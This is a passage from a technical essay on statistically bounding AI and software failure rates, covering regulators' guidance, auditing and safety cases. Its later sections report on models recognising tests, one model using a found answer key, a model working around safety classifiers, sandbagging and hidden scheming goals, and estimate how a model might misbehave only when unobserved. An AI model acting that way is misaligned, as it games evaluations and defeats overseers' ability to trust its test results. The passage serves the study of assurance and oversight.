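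Developers also publish how often human drivers have to take over from their cars, and this number has tended to fall. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the trend as evidence of safety. The trend covers many software updates, but the cars on the road run the latest one, which may have made them less safe. Takeovers also depend on the driver, who may trust the car more as it improves, watch it less, and miss dangers that would once have prompted a takeover.

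### When a clean record lowers confidence

All these counts assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for an assessor's doubt about this assumption. Their model includes the overall failure rate and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in clusters.

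At the extreme, a system fails either in every trial or in none. If its overall failure rate is 0.001, it has a 99.9% chance of a clean record of any length. A system with independent failures and a rate of 0.0001 is ten times as reliable, but has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 trials without a failure. A clean record that long therefore favours the less reliable system.

If the same assessor with 90% belief now assigns 1% of the prior to positively correlated trials, confidence in a failure rate below 0.001 under the worst prior rises to 98% after about 4,500 failure-free trials. It then falls below 95% at about 15,600 trials and to 38% at 50,000.

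Success can look like bad news here because the assessor has allowed for an explanation of it that more trials of the same kind cannot refute. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are too easy and a faulty oracle (the person or program that decides whether each result is correct). To rule these out, the assessor needs other evidence, such as a check that the oracle detects deliberately planted failures.

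A few failures can help, because a record with both successes and failures rules out a system that always or never fails. Confidence can then eventually approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes required. The decline also disappears if the assessor initially believes the system has no faults. Salako and Zhao consider this plausible for a simple system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but not for software based on machine learning.

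A small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on a system's failure rate. In one example, a system passed 100,000 tests, and the assessor's goal was a failure rate of 0.00001. Assuming independence, the 99% upper limit was 0.000047. With a 0.35% belief in positive correlation, the limit was 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

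A record may also lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to overrule a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not, or by not intervening when it should. Some logs record only that it failed, not which type of failure occurred.

Leaving failure types out of the log can make a conservative calculation far too optimistic after one failure, though it makes no difference when there are no failures. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 10 billion more correct decisions using a log without failure types, but about 10 trillion using a log with them.

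The difference comes from which monitors the assessor's belief allows. Suppose the assessor states a lowest possible rate for all failures together, but not for each type. The belief then allows a good monitor that sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. One missed danger would rule out that monitor, and under the worst prior, confidence would drop to zero and never recover. If the log records the event only as "a failure", the calculation treats it as a failure the good monitor could have made. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible mix of types and using the lowest.

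Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the log does not show whether there would have been one otherwise. An analyst has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct and that neither the software nor its environment changes significantly.

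### Operating records for a learned objective

A chatbot's answer counts as a trial only if somebody judges it. A popular chatbot can produce answers much faster than a fleet of cars can produce trials. At a million answers a day, 830 answers take 72 seconds. But Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's output often takes longer than producing it. To bound the rate of severe failures at one in a billion answers, people would have to judge 3 billion answers, which at a minute each would take about 25,000 years of full-time work.

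A developer could rely on complaints instead, but users do not notice every failure. If they report one failure in ten, independently of everything else, the assessor with 90% belief needs about 8,300 answers without a complaint instead of 830. This correction works only if the developer knows the reporting rate, which may vary by type of failure. For example, users may report nearly all insults but almost no misplaced decimal points.

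For a learned objective, training is likely to produce the same failures that people overlook. If the original raters missed wrong doses, similar people reading the operating record would probably miss them too. Scoring the record with the reward model would be worse, since it would count the wrong doses as successes. Salako and Zhao describe this problem as a faulty oracle, and a longer record does not expose it. Experts could expose it by checking a random sample of answers against medical references.

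The assessor's initial belief is also harder to justify. A reward model has no simple specification that engineers could verify it against. A held-out test cannot supply the belief directly, because its 95% confidence level is not a probability for this particular system. The assessor also cannot use the same answers both to form the belief and as the operating record.

Updates limit how long any operating record stays relevant. After retraining, the assessor can carry over the old record only with separate evidence that the new policy is no worse. The figures for cars show how much difference a 20% doubt about this can make. A change to the system prompt or a filter raises the same question.

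Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about machine learning, keep doubts about assumptions separate from the doubt calculated with a statistical technique, and then combine them. If the calculation leaves a 5% doubt and the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the log misses an important type of failure, the total doubt could be as high as 15%, which would reduce confidence from 95% to as low as 85%.

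The method carries over best when a simple program can recognise the failure. A medical chatbot could pass every prescription through a check that blocks doses above a fixed adult maximum. Engineers could verify the check, which would give the initial belief some basis, and leave the check unchanged when they retrain the model. But Zhao and colleagues point out that how well a safety subsystem works depends on the demands the learned part places on it. A retrained model might start prescribing children doses that are below the adult maximum but still dangerous, and the check would let those doses through.

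## What regulators have asked for and accepted

Aviation authorities have set numerical safety targets for decades, and one of them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has asked for statistical bounds on machine learning. The request is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is provisional guidance, not law, but it gives companies an early view of what EASA is likely to expect before approving a system.

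### A bound as a certification objective

Objective LM-04 consists of one sentence: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The applicant is a company seeking approval, for example for a system that uses camera images to guide a pilot to a runway. The bound concerns the gap between a model's error on its training data, $E_{\text{in}}$, and its error in operation, $E_{\text{out}}$. The applicant states how large a gap is tolerable, $\varepsilon$, and how likely a larger one may be, $\delta$:

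$$P(|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \varepsilon) > 1-\delta.$$

As in Hoeffding's inequality, the probability refers to the datasets that the developer might have drawn. EASA gives an example based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, which measures the complexity of a family of models. With $n$ training examples, the gap is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If $d$ and $n$ are both one million, this comes to 83 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 730 million examples, because the bound must hold for every model in the family. EASA acknowledges that such bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data".

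EASA therefore accepts, for now, the alternative of computing the bound from a large test set. Objective LM-14 separately requires applicants to verify the bound on test data. For a large network, applicants may thus use held-out testing both to compute the bound and to verify it. If they used the same data for both, the verification would add no evidence.

EASA also commissioned research on the problem. In *MLEAP* (May 2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several bounds on aviation tasks, including transcribing air traffic controllers' speech and finding damage in photographs of aircraft. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so using them to compare models would favour the wrong ones.

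Tighter bounds have appeared since then, including Lamb and colleagues' PAC-Bayes certificates for safety judges. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tightens bounds using formal verification, in which software proves properties of a trained network, and avoids approximations that could make the bounds invalid.

Several of EASA's other requirements protect the conditions a held-out test depends on. For safety-related systems, the test set may not share any data points with the training or validation data. If the developer changes the model after a poor result, the old test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, likewise allows testing several models on one test set only under careful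 control.

Developers must also assess any change they make after training, such as rounding the weights, because it may alter the model's behaviour. EASA does not currently accept systems that continue learning in operation. That would exclude a policy that updates itself on user feedback, even if the original policy was certified.

### The objective splits in two

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy on a learned objective. The document still appears as "Proposed" on the agency's download page.

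Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* and found that LM-04 had been split into two objectives. S-LM-06 covers what the developer can promise before training (a priori), while SU-LM-14 covers what the developer can verify about the trained model (a posteriori). SU-LM-14 also includes the old requirement to verify the bound on test data. The split makes it clearer that a held-out test can meet only SU-LM-14. Christensen and colleagues consider bounds from learning theory still too loose to meet S-LM-06 for large networks.

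A PAC-Bayes bound might meet this objective if the developer limited the size of the update in advance. The formula that Zhu and colleagues used for fine-tuned language models gives a penalty of 2.7 percentage points for a 1,000-bit update trained on 500,000 independent prompts. The developer would know this penalty before training. The training error would still be unknown, but the objective concerns only the gap between training error and error on new prompts. This approach works only for a small change to an existing model.

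EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into formal specifications. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA says is meant to carry the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. When EASA (2026) described its programme to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, the first notice was still a proposal, and the list of recent work did not include a second.

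### Checking every input

Christensen and colleagues, who work mostly on a collision-avoidance system called ACAS X, avoid using a statistical bound. ACAS X is the planned replacement for the system that now tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers calculated the best advice in advance for a grid of possible encounters and stored it in a table. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes. A neural network can store most of the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

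A "Safety Net" corrects these errors as follows.

1. Train a network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry and save the correct advice wherever the network is wrong.
3. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point. Use the saved correction if there is one and the network's answer otherwise.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one that tells pilots to turn and one that tells them to climb or descend.

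| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Overfitting does no harm here because the developer has checked every input on the grid. The gap in LM-04 is therefore certain to be zero at those points. Even a poor network would meet this standard, although it would need more memory for corrections. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the method satisfies LM-04, but this is their own interpretation, and they built prototypes rather than certified products.

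Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point. In the turning system, the grid includes distances of 48,000 and 56,000 feet but none in between, and its values for the other aircraft's bearing are 9 degrees apart. The guarantee does not show that the advice for the nearest grid point is right for the actual encounter. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of encounters.

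The grid also grows very quickly with the number of variables. Both aircraft in the turning system fly at a fixed 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each network instead of 53,792. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different prompts of just ten tokens.

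Learned objectives also pose a harder problem, which unlimited computing power would not solve. A Safety Net requires a table that gives the right output for every input, and developers learn an objective from people because they have no such table. If they filled one in with a reward model, the Safety Net would reproduce all of the reward model's mistakes.

### Priors in medical trials

Regulators have more experience with Bayesian evidence in medicine. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials*, and a 2026 draft covers drugs and biological products. A manufacturer with good results from earlier studies can include them in a prior and may then need a smaller trial.

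The FDA's 2010 guidance calls for agreement on the prior and the statistical model before the trial starts, because different priors can lead to different decisions. A prior based on data from other studies is easier to defend than one based on expert opinion, which can delay approval if the agency's advisers disagree with the experts. The FDA also recommends that the prior probability of the manufacturer's claim be lower than the probability needed for success. This would rule out the prior of the assessor in the conservative Bayesian inference example, who was 95% confident at the start and therefore needed no trials.

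Manufacturers must also show how often the planned trial would lead to a wrong decision. They simulate the trial many times under different assumptions about how well the device works, and count how often a device that is not good enough would pass. This is a worst-case check on a Bayesian method, because they calculate the error rate for a particular bad device, however unlikely the prior makes that device.

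In the same example, the assessor who started at 90% needed only 830 failure-free trials, but a system just below the required reliability had a 44% chance of passing them. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 2,995 trials, the same number as with no prior, so strict control of the error rate removes the prior's advantage. The FDA may accept a higher error rate when it trusts the prior information. At a 20% error rate, for example, the assessor would need 1,609 trials.

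The FDA's approach, applied to Brown and Niekum's bounds on policy loss, would require simulations with demonstrators whose values are unlikely under the prior and whose competence differs from the assumed level. Their main experiment tested neither condition. Before approving the assumed level of rationality, a regulator would want results like those from their test with fallible demonstrators, and the failure rate for the least favourable demonstrators.

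The FDA notes that medical devices usually act physically and locally, and often evolve in small steps, so results for an older device can be informative about a new one. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on prompts unrelated to the new data, so evidence about the previous policy is a weaker prior.

### General AI rules without a number

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) examines the EU AI Act, the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST, and China's rules on algorithms and generative AI. It finds that no major framework states an acceptable failure rate or gives a method for verifying one. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but providers choose the thresholds, so two companies could certify similar systems against very different failure rates.

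Levy and Perl propose certification in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and describes the conditions under which the system must work. They compare this maximum to a speed limit, which reflects how much risk a society accepts in return for mobility. Then the developer or an outside body tests whether the system stays within the maximum. They would require a new test whenever the developer materially updates the system or its conditions of use change.

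One example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. The authority divides this allowance among hazards such as glare and a scratched lens, according to how often each occurs. If glare is present 0.5% of the time and the system fails once in every 10 million hours of glare, glare accounts for half the allowance.

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing methods called RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights.

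1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. Test whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, after a mathematical transformation if necessary.
4. Use the fitted normal curve to estimate how often the wrong answer's confidence would cross a chosen threshold.
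5. Repeat for other images, average the results and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The method relies on a normal curve to estimate failure rates far below anything in the sample, and this is its main weakness. Suppose one altered copy in 100,000 makes the network miss a pedestrian, for a reason that does not affect the other copies. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of including no such case. The sampled values may then fit a normal curve perfectly and imply a failure rate of one in a billion, although the true rate is 10,000 times as high. A test of normality cannot detect this kind of failure because the sample contains no example of it.

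Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1 percentage point of exact calculations for small collision-avoidance networks. For language models with random typing errors, the confidence values often failed the normality test, but the estimates were still within 0.17 points in two comparisons with exact values. Robustness in those two comparisons was about 94%, which means a failure rate of about 6%. An error of 0.17 points is small relative to that rate, but it is 1.7 million times the target of one in a billion.

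If the values aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either narrowing the certified conditions until the values are, or checking every possible input. Narrowing restores the formal guarantee only for the conditions that remain. A developer who drops difficult conditions because their values aren't normal may get a certificate that excludes the cases users most need it to cover. Levy and Perl therefore want the excluded conditions recorded.

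Random alterations are also a poor model of deliberate attacks and of optimisation against a learned objective. RoMA treats failures as accidents, in line with aviation practice, and makes no claim about deliberate attacks. A reward model might give stable scores to thousands of randomly altered answers and still overrate the one answer that training finds. Sampling real attacks is an alternative for systems that face hostile users. One of Lamb and colleagues' certificates covers a dataset consisting entirely of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but it would no longer hold if attackers changed their methods.

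The method also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because it starts only from correctly classified images. If the braking system misses 2% of pedestrians in unaltered images, the calculation excludes those images, and a certificate could still show almost perfect robustness.

Finally, Hoeffding's inequality is far too weak for the example's target. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give it. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is

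$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The exact binomial limit would require far fewer trials, 4.6 billion independent ones without a failure, but it still limits failures per trial, not per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an hourly target may require a much lower failure rate per image. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for it.

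The proposal's first stage does not depend on these methods. An authority could decide, for example, that a medical chatbot may give a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of answers to a specified population of questions. An assessor could then have medical experts judge a sample of answers and apply the exact binomial limit, which does not assume normality. A public threshold would also stop the developer from choosing an acceptable failure rate after seeing the results.

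### Standards and auditors

Under the EU AI Act, technical standards are supposed to give companies a concrete way to comply. In 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act so that the high-risk rules would start once standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

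Some certification bodies have written their own criteria in the meantime. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) published an audit catalogue that it has been developing with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. The catalogue combines a statistical definition of where the system will operate, risk-based minimum performance requirements, and statistical tests on independently sampled data. These are the elements of a held-out test, so an auditor can apply them without deciding whether a developer's prior was reasonable, but the result still depends on how well the sample matches later use.

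The United States has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks and executive action. As Levy and Perl recount, a 2023 executive order imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent AI developers, but a 2025 order revoked it, and Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026. NIST's voluntary framework has become a reference standard worldwide. Organisations that follow it are expected to set their own limit on how much risk they will tolerate before they interpret any measurements.

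## Which assumptions an outside auditor can check

Suppose a developer tells an outside auditor that medical experts judged a chatbot's answers to 3,000 held-out questions and found no dangerous dose. The exact binomial formula then gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The auditor can repeat the arithmetic in a minute, but checking the assumptions takes much longer, and some of them can't be confirmed before release.

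The table lists the main assumptions and the kinds of bound that need them. The column on operating records refers to conservative Bayesian inference.

| Assumption | Held-out test | PAC-Bayes bound | Credible bound on policy loss | Operating record | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the stated population | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Records, or drawing the sample |
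| Untouched test data | Yes | No | No | No | Records |
| Prior or belief fixed without using the data | No prior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Records |
| Tested system is the deployed one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after every update | Records |
| Independent trials | Yes | Yes | Independent choices, given the reward | Yes | Own test, in part |
| Correct model of human choice | No | No | Yes | No | Own test, in part |
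| Measured cost matches real harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own test, in part |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Yes | Yes | Only if tests are used to learn what the policy does | No | Own test can refute it |
| Stable use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after release |
| Truth among the hypotheses | No | No | Yes | No | Not checkable |

A credible bound doesn't need randomly sampled demonstrations, but the two assumptions that only it needs are harder to check.

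### What records can establish

A developer's records can show how it drew the sample, who used the test data, when it fixed the prior and which system it tested. The auditor also needs to know who could have altered those records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence on this basis. The weakest evidence is an AI system's account of what it did, followed by logs that the developer controls. Logs are stronger if an outside witness holds digital fingerprints of them, because any later change can then be detected. The strongest records come from protected hardware, which also prevents anyone from fabricating them before the witness receives the fingerprints.

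A dated commitment can show that a prior came before the data. The developer writes the prior to a file, computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and gives the hash to a witness. After the data are collected, the developer reveals the file, and the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.

This doesn't show that the developer lodged only one prior. A developer who lodged 1,000 could reveal whichever gave the best result. This matters little for a PAC-Bayes bound, because correcting for all 1,000 priors adds only $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, to the numerator under the square root. With a 1,000-bit update and 10,000 examples, the margin grows by less than 0.1 percentage points. A credible bound has no such correction. In the cleaning-robot example, two priors gave very different limits from the same demonstrations, so a developer who had lodged both could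 choose which limit to report. The auditor therefore needs the witness's full list of commitments.

Auditors can most reliably keep test questions from a developer by writing the questions themselves, but a model may still find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the style of a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. Auditors should therefore check what a model can access during a test as well as what it saw in training.

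Genuine records can still cover the wrong cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 public web addresses from which the operator excluded 82 because the readings might be partial. Of these readings, 74 stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A valid digital signature on such a file authenticates only the first part of the page. They recommend that every important record include whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the operator left out and why. In the chatbot example, a size limit might remove the longest conversations, where dosing errors could be most common.

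To establish which system the experts tested, the auditor has to match the system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings as well as the fingerprint of the model's weights, because the same weights can be used in different systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights and different safeguards. It also reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

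### What the auditor can test

An auditor can design independence into a test more easily than verify it afterwards. Failures may cluster by prompt, user or judge, but a record with no failures contains no evidence about clustering. To design independence in, the auditor can draw questions independently and collect one answer to each.

If several answers share a prompt, a formula from survey sampling gives their approximate worth. With a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, $n$ answers are worth

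$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers to one prompt count as about nine. This applies to the precision of an average. For a record without failures, counting prompts is safer.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same formula to reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of AI judges counts as at most two independent ones. Suppose two judges each overlook 10% of wrong doses. Both will overlook the same wrong dose 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 5.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. A human expert shares no software with the chatbot, but the two may still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

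An auditor can also test the model of human choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer answer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they should prefer A to C 84% of the time. The auditor can check this by collecting new comparisons. The rationality parameter needs a separate test, with people pursuing a known reward. In Trinh and colleagues' study, participants made mistakes at different rates on the two tasks, so a value estimated on one task may not suit another. Neither test shows that people's choices reflect what is good for them.

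The auditor can help check whether the measured failure rate reflects harm by planting known errors among the answers that experts review. If the experts catch only half of the planted wrong doses, the 0.1% limit on observed failures becomes a 0.2% limit on actual ones, assuming that real errors are equally hard to spot. The test covers only errors that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't measure how often a wrong dose injures a patient.

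### Behaviour in tests and in use

A held-out test predicts later behaviour only if the system acts the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that can recognise tests could act differently during them, and researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Its measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest.

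These scores come from asking models directly whether they are being tested, so they may overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted. A model could also hide what it knows. The real conversations came from public collections. The identity of the model that wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, so style accounts for part of the result.

There is also evidence that models recognise tests without being asked. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into words. The translations showed signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 internally associated one prompt with a published experiment on deceptive behaviour, although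 its answer never mentioned the experiment.

Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

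The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's written reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

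If recognition changes behaviour, the i.i.d. assumption fails even when test questions match real ones in topic and wording. Suppose the chatbot recognises 90% of test questions and is always careful with those, but answers the other 10% as it would in real use. Then only about 300 of the 3,000 trials give evidence about real use, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the chatbot recognises every test question, the test places no limit on failures in real use, however many questions the auditor adds.

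Li and colleagues' AUROC scores allow a rough estimate of how often a model could misbehave in real use while rarely doing so in tests. The estimate assumes that a model's ratings of how test-like conversations seem follow two normal curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. With an AUROC of 0.89, a model that misbehaved only when most confident that it was in real use could do so in 9% of real conversations and 0.1% of tests. With an AUROC of 0.76, it could do so in about 2% of real conversations at the same test rate. Li and colleagues did not study whether any model uses its ability to recognize tests this way.

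Recognition can also make trials dependent. If all 3,000 questions arrive under the same unusual system prompt, the chatbot may recognise all of them or none. A clean record would then be closer to one observation than to 3,000 independent ones.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over tests and real use cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two. Suppose half the cases are tests. A model that misbehaves in every real case and never in a test averages 50%, and so does one that misbehaves half the time in both. An auditor therefore has to estimate the rate in tests, $P_T$, and the rate in use, $P_D$, separately. They call the difference $P_T - P_D$ the evaluation differential. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety case allows 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the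 safety claim fails although the model passed the test.

One proposal for estimating the differential is to present the same tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use. People try to tell the two apart without being told which is which. The auditor then runs both on the same version of the model and removes suspected clues one at a time. If nobody can construct a realistic version, the claim remains undetermined. This is most likely for severe harms, because an extreme scenario may have no everyday counterpart. Even a measured difference of zero could mean that the model detected that both versions were tests.

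A check that takes less work is to count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a language model called Beam. The rate in the developers' safety tests, apart from one on jailbreaks, was consistent with the rate on deployment prompts. The report notes that a model's not mentioning a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of the test. This check may become less reliable as models learn to control their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the strongest models Anthropic has tested at doing so.

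### Assumptions that remain open at release

Nobody can check in advance that people will keep using a system in the same way. A developer can only monitor use and specify which changes would void the bound. For the chatbot, the 0.1% bound might become void if questions about children exceeded 5% of the total. Such a rule limits how long the developer relies on an outdated bound, but some harm may occur before the monitor detects the change.

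Monitoring can also find behaviour too rare to appear reliably in a test. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a test of 3,000 independent trials would have a 74% chance of finding no example. But the monitor can miss cases, so its count may be too low.

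Credible bounds assume that the true reward function is among the hypotheses. An auditor can sometimes refute this assumption, for instance if demonstrators often do things that are nearly impossible under every hypothesis, but can never confirm it. Even if a hypothesis fits the demonstrations well, an omitted reward function might fit equally well. The auditor can recalculate the bound with other priors and more hypotheses, and report how much it changes.

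### The bound inside a safety case

A safety case can state each assumption as a separate claim, with evidence for it and a record of objections. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that would weaken or overturn a claim. The main claim might be, for example, that a chatbot will give a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of answers over the next three months.

| Supporting claim | Possible defeater | Evidence that could answer it |
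|---|---|---|
| The 3,000 questions are a random sample of real ones | The log omits very long conversations | A count of the omitted conversations and expert review of a sample |
| The experts tested the system that patients use | The developer later changed the system prompt | Matching fingerprints of the weights, prompt and filters |
| The experts recognise dangerous doses | They overlook misplaced decimal points | Their results on planted errors |
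| The chatbot treats test questions like real ones | It recognises the test's format | The same questions in a realistic format, and expert review of answers from real use |
| Patients' questions will stay similar | A partnership brings in many parents | Monitoring, with a limit at which the claim lapses |

The statistical result supports the main claim only if all five assumptions hold. If the auditor is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75%, and that doesn't include the uncertainty in the statistical result itself.

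In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording objections. The form records who raised the objection and how, what the objection assumes, which part of the system it concerns, what risk remains after any fix, and what event should reopen it. They based the form on 46 papers and tried it on two cyber-physical systems, so its usefulness for language models is untested.

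METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had separated one such assumption from its test results. Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Claude Opus 4.6, and also that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. A reviewer can accept the test results and still dispute the claim about hiding.

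*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) shows how much can depend on these supporting claims. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm through hidden goals only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic awareness of its situation, and that test results showed it lacked at least one of these. The review challenged the premise as well as the tests. Software failures have caused serious damage without exceptional stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release at Knight Capital in 2012 lost the company more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders.

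The reviewers judged DeepMind's stealth tests by whether the tasks measured the right ability, how reliably the model did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. A tight statistical bound would make the model's poor scores more certain, but it would not show whether the tasks measure stealth or whether the results transfer. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, and that the tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.

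The review team had little contact with DeepMind and no access to unpublished safety analyses, so some gaps may be in what DeepMind published rather than in its work. The review also held the case to the standards for a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case for one. The reviewers found weaknesses in the argument but didn't show that the model was dangerous.

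### Whether behavioural evidence is enough

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that no improvement in behavioural testing will be enough to verify that a model has no hidden objective, doesn't deceive strategically or won't contribute to a loss of control. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or the presence of a capability.

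Suppose an auditor is initially 90% sure that a model has no hidden objective, and assigns 8% to an objective that tests would expose and 2% to one that the model would conceal. Clean test results rule out the first kind of objective, so by Bayes' rule the auditor's confidence rises to 97.8%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce the remaining 2.2%, because the results would be clean whether the model had no hidden objective or was concealing one.

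Many safety cases need only a limit on harmful behaviour in use, and operating records can support that without showing what objective the model learned. The argument for certifying the objective is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic, because the developer cannot wait for an operating record.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and support it in three ways:

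- a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
- an experiment that finds components whose removal makes refusals much less common;
- a comparison showing that this internal structure appeared during safety training.

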